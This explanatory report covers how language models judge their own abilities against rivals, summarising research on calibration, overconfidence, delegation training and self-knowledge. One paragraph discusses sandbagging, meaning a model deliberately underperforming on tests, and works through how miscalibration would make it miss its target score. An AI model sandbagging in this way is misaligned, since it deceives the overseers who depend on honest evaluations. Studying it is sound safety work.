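# How AI systems judge their own capabilities against rivals, and how those judgements compare with outside tests

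## What it takes for an AI system to judge itself against a rival

In artificial intelligence research, self-assessment is a system's own estimate of how well it performs. The system may give the estimate in words, as a probability, or through a choice, such as whether to take on a task or pass it to another system. Most of the research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accurate estimates are useful because they let an assistant hand over a job that is beyond it, whereas an overconfident assistant will attempt the job and leave its user to deal with the failure.

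If a programmer asks a chatbot whether it codes better than a named competitor, the chatbot will answer within seconds and may sound well informed. Whether the answer deserves any trust depends on what information the model had before it answered.

### What a model has to go on

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word fragment is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers make the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of existing text well, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this further training and from extra computation when the model is used. So the same model can be better or worse at programming depending on how much computation it gets,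 which the programmer's question doesn't specify.

A model's training text contains plenty about AI models, including their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. But those scores belong to earlier models. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which contains the instructions Anthropic gives its model Claude Opus 5, puts the limit of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, is dated 24 July. Its training text is therefore very unlikely to have included those results. This order is normal, because a developer has to finish a model before it can test the finished version. The same delay leaves the model with an outdated picture of its competitors.

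Instructions supply part of the information a model lacks. Developers usually put a system prompt, which the user does not see, before the user's first message. In the prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model its name, lists its sibling models and places a tier called Mythos above it. Anthropic also describes a suspension of two siblings in June 2026 and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". The product section names no competitor's model. Some prompts also rank the model. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "the most intelligent generally available model". Anthropic may have had good grounds for that claim, but the model is given only the claim, so if it tells a user that it leads the field, it may simply be repeating its developer.

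Outsiders cannot always check for such hints. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) got Fable 5.1 to describe rules for ending conversations that do not appear in its published prompt. According to the model, the rules came from extra instructions that depend on which features are switched on. Willison uses another company's model to summarise changes in Claude's prompts, partly because the prompts might influence Claude's opinion of them.

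Without a system prompt, a model may not know which model "you" refers to when a programmer asks it to compare itself with a competitor. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked several models about their identity without a system prompt and found them often confused about which model they were. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test how consistently models describe themselves, and the models that named the wrong maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A model that is wrong about its own identity could swap itself and its competitor when comparing them.

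The programmer could also paste test results into the conversation. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models nine coding contracts in a row and told them the result of each one they accepted. Several models became more cautious as their failures accumulated and others hardly changed, but all of the models remained too optimistic.

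*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour when given different information. Models estimated how often they would, for example, drop a correct answer when a user objects, and these predictions were correlated with measured rates (0 means no relation, 1 means perfect tracking). The correlation was 0.04 when models had only a description of the situation, 0.19 when they were shown their own measured record in other situations, and 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions. Most of the evaluations measured conduct rather than skill. On the only one that measured capability, the correlations were 0.06, 0.10 and 0.43, so there too models given only a description could barely predict where they would do well.

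A chatbot with a search tool can look up current scores for itself and its rival that are missing from its training data. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to point users to web search wherever its knowledge may be out of date. An answer based on scores found this way summarises other people's measurements and inherits their errors, including the statistical error in any benchmark score. Without search or pasted results, a model normally has no access to its own test results or its rival's.

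### Four different judgements

Even a question about a single task, such as "Can you fix this bug?", requires a definition of success, because a model's output varies from one try to the next. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) let each model attempt every question five times. They counted a mathematics problem as within a model's ability if at least one attempt was right, but required three right answers on multiple-choice science questions, where a guess can easily succeed.

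To answer "How good a programmer are you?", a model has to estimate its general level, for example the share of a fixed set of 500 bugs that it would repair. This requires some information about the whole set as well as about the model itself. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models can forecast benchmark scores before anyone runs the experiment. The models had difficulty predicting exact scores but gave useful signals about which benchmarks were harder. Those signals don't show how any two systems compare on those benchmarks.

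The programmer asked how the system ranks against a rival. Answering requires knowing the general ability of both systems, measured on the same tasks and under the same conditions. The ranking may change with the tasks, since one system may be ahead on web pages and behind on debugging. "When will you overtake it?" is about future rank, so answering it also requires knowing how fast each system's successors will improve. A model that is good at one of these judgements may not be good at the others. For example, it might predict very well which bugs it will fix but have no information about the competitor.

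### How researchers score the estimates

A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so it solves about 70 of every 100 tasks to which it gives 70%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of forecasts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Say a model gives 90% to 60 tasks and solves 45 of them (75%), and gives 50% to another 40 tasks and solves 20. The gaps are 15 points and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points.

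Barkan and colleagues define *overconfidence* as a model's predicted success rate minus its true success rate. A model that predicts it will solve 80% of its tasks but solves 55% is overconfident by 25 percentage points. When they measured this on 1,140 Python tasks, every model was overconfident.

*Discrimination* concerns whether confidence separates the tasks that succeed from the tasks that fail. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model gave 90% and 60% to two tasks that it solved, and 70% and 30% to two that it failed, the solved task would have the higher confidence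 in three of the four possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Adding ten points to every forecast would raise overconfidence from 12.5 points to 22.5, but the order of the forecasts, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts this insensitivity against the measure.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of the probabilities, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

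The measures can give very different results for the same model. The table below shows three sets of forecasts for ten tasks, seven of which the model solves.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every task | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 90% for every task | 20 points | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the seven solved, 20% for the three failed | −1 point | 1 | 0.019 |

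The flat 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help in choosing among the ten tasks, because they give a hopeless task the same odds as an easy one. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes that the expected calibration error misses this problem, while the Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell tasks apart. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) mentions that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. For the flat 70% forecasts, the calibration part is zero, so the whole score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) comes from the failure to sort the tasks.

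Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to decide before answering whether to solve a mathematics problem itself or delegate it to a stronger system. After training on explanations written by a stronger model, it chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could in fact solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, whereas attempting every problem would have been the correct decision 81.8% of the time. These figures imply that, of every 100 problems, the model kept about 11 of the 18 it couldn't solve and delegated about 10 that it could. Training that rewarded each correct decision did better, with 87.8% of decisions correct.

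Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize ranking or scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, a ranking measure, because the confidence models report is often on the wrong scale. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a pure ranking measure as less useful in deployment. Scale matters a great deal for the programmer's question, because a model could inflate every estimate about itself by the same amount and appear to overtake its competitor without changing its AUROC.

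### Why a comparison is harder than an estimate

Write the claim "I am better by d" as one estimate minus another. Then

claimed lead = true lead + (error about oneself − error about the rival).

Suppose a chatbot's true score on a coding test is 70 and its competitor's is 75. If the chatbot overestimates both scores by 10 points, it puts itself at 80 and the competitor at 85, and still gets the gap right because the errors cancel. If it overestimates its own score by 10 points but the competitor's by only 4, it arrives at 80 and 79 and wrongly ranks itself first. The order reverses because the 6-point difference between the errors exceeds the true gap of 5 points. When two systems' true scores are closer, a smaller difference between the errors is enough to reverse their order.

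Suppose instead that the errors are random, so that each estimate is right on average but typically off by 4 points (a standard deviation of 4), with bell-shaped and unrelated errors. The error of the difference is then typically √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is larger than the gap, and the chatbot would name the wrong winner about 19% of the time. If the two errors tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the difference falls to 2.5 points and the chatbot names the wrong winner about 2% of the time. Asking many times and averaging the answers can also reduce random error, but it doesn't reduce the chatbot's bias in its own favour, which affects every answer.

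Blandfort and Pawar offer some evidence on how much of a model's error is shared with other models. On their capability evaluation, the average results of other models predicted a given model's results across subjects with a correlation of 0.83, so what is hard for one model is mostly hard for the rest. This helps in predicting whether a model will pass a chemistry test, but much less in predicting its rank, since a hard subject lowers both systems' scores. Blandfort and Pawar also found an error that would not cancel in a comparison. When asked about harmful behaviour, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave, on the same information, for capable AI agents in general. That figure should not be applied to coding skill, but it shows the kind of error that distorts the comparison in the example, a bias in favour of oneself that does not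 extend to others.

Predicting future rank requires the same subtraction, applied to rates of improvement. If the chatbot's successive models gain 5 points a year and the competitor's gain 4, the 5-point gap closes in five years. A forecaster who estimates 6 points a year for the chatbot and 3 for the competitor is off by only one point a year on each, but will predict that the chatbot catches up in 20 months.

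## How well models predict their own success on a task

The narrowest question in the programmer's comparison is whether the chatbot will complete one particular job. A model's *in-advance confidence* is the probability of success it gives before starting. Most research has measured confidence after the model has an answer to inspect, which is too late to help decide whether to attempt the job.

Yang and colleagues report that *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) distinguished a model's estimate of the probability that an answer it has already written is true from its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer at all, and found that larger models could give useful signals when asked in the right format. Later work has confirmed that models have some ability to tell which tasks they will solve, but their estimates of how often they will succeed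 have been less accurate.

### Confidence before the first attempt

The first of three experiments that Barkan and colleagues published in December 2025 used 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with automatic checks. They showed a model each problem, told it not to start solving yet, warned that failing later would have serious consequences, and asked only for its percentage chance of success. In separate runs, they had the model solve the problems. They switched off the models' ability to reason at length before replying, because a model could use it to solve the problem while estimating its chances. The results therefore describe the newer models in a weaker mode than the one many people use.

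The models came from three families: Meta's Llama (up to Llama 4), OpenAI's GPT (up to GPT 5.1) and Anthropic's Claude (up to Sonnet 4.5). All were overconfident. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, while the Llama and GPT families showed no trend. Most models in all three families distinguished tasks they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance, but only the Claude models improved at this as they became more capable. The Claude models started from a low base, and most were still worse at this, as measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models.

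In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary asked three more recent models to estimate their chances of success on terminal tasks, which are jobs done by typing commands, such as repairing a code repository or configuring a server. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, while Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each predicted rate below is the sum of the reported success rate and the reported overconfidence.

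| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Predicted rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

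On TBLite, GLM-5.2 beats Qwen3.5-9B by 31 points, but their forecasts of their own success differ by only 6 points. For example, both gave themselves an 88% chance on a task involving a server with token authentication, which GLM-5.2 solved in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts still carry some information, since it predicted an 18% chance on another task and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

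On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40 (lower is better). Forecasting each model's average success rate for every task would have scored 0.20 or lower for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 or lower for each small model. The models' task-by-task estimates were therefore less accurate than a constant forecast, mainly because they were too high.

Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by half from TBLite to the harder benchmark, while its forecast fell by about a fifth. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose confidence responded less to question difficulty than people's does. They also found that telling a model to answer as an expert or a layman changed its stated confidence but not its accuracy. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*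 reports that on coding tasks, weaker models are more overconfident, and overconfidence is greater in rarer programming languages.

If a model's confidence varies less than its accuracy, the model should overrate itself on hard material and underrate itself on easy material. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of the underrating in *LADDER*. They asked 18 models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to estimate their accuracy in 20 academic subjects without seeing any results. Eleven underestimated their accuracy. Every model that answered more than 88% of the questions correctly underrated itself, and every model below 83% overrated itself, except Llama-3-8B, which underrated itself by 3 points. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model that is right 95% of the time can overrate itself by at most 5 points. But the three Claude models underrated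 themselves by 15 to 23 points, far more than this limit explains.

Errors of this kind can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-7B estimated its own accuracy at roughly 86% and Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 68%, but their actual accuracies were 61% and 90%. These estimates are calculated by adding each model's average error to its actual accuracy. So although studies usually find that models are overconfident on difficult coding tasks, subtracting the same amount from every model's estimate would not correct the errors.

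### What overconfidence costs

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment offered the model nine coding contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined.

The researchers took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used these to fill all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so that on average half of the contracts were within a model's ability. They swapped a few tasks to keep this true for GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The design leaves out every task on which the models differed, so a model could do well by recognising what is hard for models in general.

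Accepting a contract with probability of success *p* earns an average of *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1, or 2*p* − 1 dollars, which is positive when *p* is above one half. A model with perfect foresight would accept the solvable half and decline the rest, for an average of ½ × $1 + ½ × $0 = $0.50 a contract, or $4.50 over nine. Accepting everything earns an average of ½ × $1 − ½ × $1 = $0, the same as declining everything. In general, a model's average profit per contract, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts it accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts.

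A model that accepts 97% of the solvable contracts and 87% of the unsolvable ones earns 5 cents a contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts 65% of the solvable ones and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents. Both patterns are compatible with an AUROC of about 0.7, so a model can triple its profit without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than at the first. GPT 4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Although every model was instructed to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence, all of them still predicted success on more than half of the contracts at the end.

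Bad estimates were the main cause of the low profits, because the models' choices followed from what they had estimated. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold above which a model accepts and below which it declines, and found one that matched nearly all of its decisions. At the threshold a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining, which reveals how it values money. Let *u*(*w*) be the value it places on a total profit of *w* dollars. Then

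*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Suppose that a model with no profit so far accepts a task only when its chance of success is at least 70%. If $0 has a value of 0 and $1 a value of 1, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1), the value of losing a dollar, is about −2.3. The model weighs the loss more than twice as heavily as the gain, which economists call risk aversion. Every model was risk averse and preferred more profit to less.

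That is a lenient test of rationality, because Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's values from the same decisions they then used those values to explain. The prompt also asked the models to maximize profit, which would call for a threshold of 50% if their confidence were accurate. But for a model that succeeds only 50% of the time when it states 70% confidence, the right threshold is 70%. The models' caution partly offset their optimism, so a modest drop in confidence could produce a large drop in accepted contracts.

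Yang and colleagues had models choose whether to solve or delegate each of 490 mathematics problems, with no money involved. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition questions. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3, OLMo 2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families and had no training in self-assessment. All of them chose to solve a larger share of the problems than they got right in a separate attempt, and some chose to solve nearly all.

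The gap between those two shares is weaker evidence of overconfidence than an inflated probability estimate would be. A model that correctly estimates its chance of solving each problem at 60% might reasonably attempt them all. Its self-solve rate would then be 100% and its accuracy 60%, even though it had judged its ability correctly. Yang and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because a single attempt is a noisy measure of ability.

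Overconfidence also limits some of the harm a model could do. One worry in AI safety is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, it has to know which questions it can answer. Suppose it aims for 50 right answers out of 100 and expects to succeed on 80% of the questions it tries, but succeeds on only 60%. It would try 63, answer the rest wrongly on purpose, and get about 38 right. Barkan and colleagues think such undershooting would probably be detectable in current models, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

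### Confidence partway through a long task

Many tasks take dozens of steps, and a model might judge its chances better once it has started work. *Agents*, which are models that work through a task by calling tools such as a command line, can report their confidence as they go. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that this confidence should be the probability that the whole task succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. It is often unclear whether a single step was correct, because a long task usually has many valid routes.

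Barkan and colleagues used this definition in their third experiment, which asked agents to fix 499 of the 500 real software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make 70 tool calls, more than it usually needed. It estimated its chance of fixing the fault after every call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than success on the task. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, up to GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, this time with reasoning switched on for some of them.

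All of the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve with familiarity. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at separating successes from failures after submitting than after the first step. For the Sonnet models, AUROC, which measures this ability, rose at first, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, until the two groups were hard to tell apart. AUROC recovered for several Sonnet models when they were asked to reflect on the finished work. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

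*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports even larger gaps on long tasks. The agents' average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence rose. Only 31% of the tasks succeeded. The expected calibration errors, 46 points at the halfway mark and 34 at the end, match the differences between average confidence and the success rate. This is only possible if confidence exceeds success at practically every confidence level, so even the agents' low estimates were too high.

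*RoboQuest* (2026) provides evidence from the behaviour of the newest models, which it tested as controllers of a robot that has to search, inspect and test objects. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 23%. It and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always ended an episode by submitting the task as done, but only 27% of Astra's submissions and 16% of Sol's were correct. A user who assumed that a submitted task was finished would usually have been wrong. These figures don't show overconfidence in the way that stated probabilities can, because an agent that is running out of moves has little to lose by submitting.

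### Learning from a record of results

The feedback in the contract experiment was always correct, but real users accept wrong answers, dispute right ones and often don't react at all. Yin and colleagues built LADDER to find out what a model can learn about itself from such users. Each of the 18 models answered questions in 50 sessions of 50 questions, and a second language model played the user. The simulated user was an expert in three subjects, in which it was instructed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In other subjects, it sometimes accepted a wrong answer or expressed doubt. At the end of a session, the model under test read the record and estimated its own accuracy in each subject. The score is 1 minus the average error, so estimates off by 20 points on average score 0.80.

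When Yin and colleagues gave 18 models their true accuracies and asked them to report those figures, all 18 repeated them exactly and scored 1.000. Quoting benchmark results correctly therefore shows only that a model can copy a number. When the models had to work from the record of a session, 15 of the 18 did worse than they had with no information at all. GLM-5 scored 0.904 before it saw any feedback but 0.568 with the record, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 with the record.

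A follow-up tested three models on a fixed set of 398 questions to separate errors in tallying a record from errors in the feedback it contains. With complete and correct feedback, GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.995, so both can tally a clean record almost perfectly. After the researchers reversed 30% of the labels at random, the scores fell to 0.715 and 0.760, about what simple counting would produce. A model that is right 93% of the time will appear right only about 67% of the time in a record with 30% of its labels reversed (0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3), an error of 26 percentage points. The small Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.835 with clean feedback and 0.886 with the reversed labels, presumably because its own counting errors offset the false labels.

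Missing feedback lowered scores more than false feedback did. When a program did the counting across all of a model's sessions, the average score was 0.852. Correcting the false labels raised it to 0.886, and filling in the missing ones raised it to 1.000. Even an accurate record of past performance was a limited guide to new questions. One test covered six set-ups in which models used tools. In only two of them, the results on four questions per subject predicted the next four better than the overall average did.

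Without a record, DeepSeek-V4-Pro underrated itself by 68 points on average, the worst result in the study. With that overall error removed, its estimates of which subjects it was better and worse at were about as accurate as GPT-5.5's. A user could have learned from them where it was weak, but would have greatly underestimated its overall ability.

### How people compare

People misjudge themselves too, so the models' errors should be compared with human errors. The best-known comparison, *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, gave people and chatbots the same tasks. They answered trivia questions, predicted the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn sketches, as in Pictionary. The data collection took two years and covered successive versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Gemini,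 and Claude Sonnet and Haiku, according to the university's account of the study (Bittel, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*). The newest models in LADDER, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out after the study.

Before the tasks, people and chatbots both tended to overestimate how well they would do, but afterwards only people lowered their estimates. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and then typically guess that they got about 16. The chatbots, if anything, became more confident. Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches on average, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. Gemini was an extreme case. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did, and Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots.

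On some measures the chatbots did as well as people or better. In a poster on the football predictions, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) reported that ChatGPT's confidence matched its accuracy well, Bard was marginally overconfident, and people were slightly underconfident. None of the three was very good at telling their own correct predictions from their incorrect ones, with rank correlations between confidence and correctness of 0.05 to 0.24, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.62 at best. Barkan and colleagues, who did not test people themselves, interpret the full study as finding that chatbots usually make this distinction at least as well as people. They say its AUROC values resemble those they measured on code.

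In these tasks, chatbots judged their chances beforehand about as well as people did, but were much worse at revising their estimates after doing the work. One possible cause is that models are biased towards what they have just written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as a user's.

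### Training a model to judge itself

Oppenheimer suggested that chatbots might do better with thousands or millions of trials. Yang and colleagues tried something close to that with six small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They labelled a few thousand mathematics and science problems "solve" or "delegate" based on each model's five attempts at them, then trained the model to choose the right label before answering.

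In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs. Each example was either the label alone, the label with an explanation the model had written itself, or the label with an explanation by a much larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an analysis and a decision 16 times for each problem. A correct decision scores +1 and an incorrect one −1, and training makes responses that score above the average of the 16 more likely. If all 16 decisions are the same, their scores are too, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Before this training, Qwen3 models chose to solve almost every problem, so Yang and colleagues started with the problems on which the model's decisions had varied. Without that first stage, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems after training.

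The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Macro-F1 averages the quality of the "solve" and "delegate" decisions, so a model can't score well by always choosing "solve"; a perfect score is 1. The last column compares the model's accuracy on the problems after training with its accuracy before.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on bare labels | 0.41 | 13% |
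| Fine-tuning on its own explanations | 0.65 | 95% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

Fine-tuning on bare labels nearly destroyed the ability that the model was supposed to assess. The same parameters produce both the decision and the solution, so training a model to reply with one word can damage the reasoning it needs to solve a mathematics problem. The labels then become wrong because they describe the model as it was before training. Over three rounds of training on science questions, Yang and colleagues found that the model's decisions moved closer to the original labels and further from what it could still do. Checking only against the original labels would have made the training look successful. For the table above, they measured each model's ability again after training.

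Reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which may explain why the ability survived. The penalty doesn't fully explain the better decisions, though, since supervised fine-tuning with a similar penalty reached only 0.66 on the same problems. But on science questions with the 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning scored 0.57, lower than the 0.61 for fine-tuning on the model's own explanations.

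Some of what the models learned carried over to new material. On a set of olympiad problems not used in training, the share that Qwen3-4B chose to solve fell from 91% at the easiest level to 6% at the hardest. Training on mathematics or science also improved decisions about Python problems, raising macro-F1 from 0.41 to as much as 0.63. Whether the same training would work on a model the size of GPT-5.5 is unknown.

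The improvement is useful when a small model can pass problems to a stronger one. Qwen3-4B alone got 69% of 490 mathematics problems right. After training, it passed 73 of them to a model with 235 billion parameters, and together the two models got 80% right. Passing on 73 problems at random gave 72%, and sending all 490 to the large model gave 86%.

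## Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

A chatbot may warn a programmer that it makes more mistakes in rare programming languages than in Python. This is probably true, but someone who had never used that chatbot could have said the same, because most models share the weakness. A self-assessment shows self-knowledge only if it predicts the model's results better than an outsider with the same evidence could, or adds information that the outsider's prediction lacks.

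Philosophers call people's special knowledge of their own mental states *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which you feel directly and other people have to infer. Whether language models count as having anything similar depends partly on how strict the test is. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had a model write a sentence and then estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. They counted correct estimates as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) extended this experiment by giving the same text to a different model. The model that had written the sentence judged the temperature no better than the other model did, and neither beat random guessing. The estimates followed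 the style of the sentence, which both models could see.

Many tests of self-knowledge don't compare a model's judgement of itself with an outsider's. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on 15 abilities, one of which is knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. The model answers a difficult exam question and then says whether it knows how to solve it. It earns a point for a right answer with "yes" or a wrong answer with "no". A model that gets 10 of 100 questions right could score 90 by always saying "no", needing to know only that the exam is hard. The study also tested 36 people and found that most models fell well short of them in self-awareness and in judging their own thinking. That comparison doesn't show whether the models know anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't work out.

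### Predicting a model without consulting it

Blandfort and Pawar, who found that models predict their own behaviour poorly, also tested how well several kinds of outsider predict it. Their nine evaluations covered academic knowledge, demographic bias, giving up a correct answer when a user objects, and misconduct such as lying under pressure. Each evaluation measured a rate under different conditions. In the knowledge evaluation, called Capability, each condition was one of the 57 subjects in the MMLU question set, and the rate was the share of 20 questions that the model answered correctly.

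Six of the twelve entries were small and medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar tried fifteen prediction methods. They chose each method's settings using one part of the conditions and committed to their main claims before scoring the methods once on the rest.

The measured rates are uncertain. A model that knows 80% of a subject will typically score about 9 percentage points too high or too low on 20 questions, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation a perfect predictor could achieve, which they call the noise ceiling. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation in which noise outweighed the real differences between conditions. They also excluded cases in which a model never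 misbehaved, because there was nothing to predict.

The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured rates for the main methods. "Exact questions" means the predictor saw the questions or scenarios used in the measurement.

| Prediction | Information | Average over evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model about itself | Description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Model about AI in general | Description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
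| Model about itself | Its measured record | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Outside analyst about the model | The same record | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| Model about itself | Exact questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Model about AI in general | Exact questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | Exact questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Average behaviour of other models | Their measured rates | +0.53 | +0.83 |

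Predictions were no less accurate when "you" was replaced with "capable AI agents in general". The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, also made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. Averaging how other models behaved gave the best predictions, reaching 69% of the noise ceiling in the median case, compared with 27% for a model that predicted its own behaviour after being shown the exact questions.

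The last two rows have an advantage that doesn't depend on knowing the target model, because averaging cancels out individual models' errors. A fairer comparison is whether a model's answers about itself match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the answers contained much self-knowledge, the difference should have been larger.

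A self-prediction could also be less accurate than an outsider's and still contain information the outsider lacks. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar calculated how well self-predictions tracked a model's behaviour after removing everything that the other models' average could explain. Predictions made from a description added nothing reliable. Predictions made with the exact questions in view still correlated with behaviour at 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This is the study's best evidence for self-knowledge, but a model that reads the questions more carefully than the others would produce the same result without knowing anything special about itself.

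The larger models were not clearly better at predicting from a description. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, their predictions scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale is still possible.

### What the Capability results leave open

The Capability column seems to settle whether a model knows its own strengths, since other models' scores predict them far better than the model itself does. But on this evaluation there was almost nothing for self-knowledge to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the variation as

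1 − (*r* / *c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that it explains, and dividing by the ceiling allows for noise. For Capability the result is about 0.04. With *r* at 0.83, this implies a ceiling of roughly 0.85, so the other models' average was already close to the best possible prediction.

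By contrast, the share reaches about 0.97 when models play an airline's customer service agent and have to refuse requests that break company policy. Self-predictions of policy violations scored +0.11 there, while predictions about AI in general and the average behaviour of other models both scored −0.09. Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, but it could easily be chance because the test had only seven conditions. The models also saw only the opening of a long conversation.

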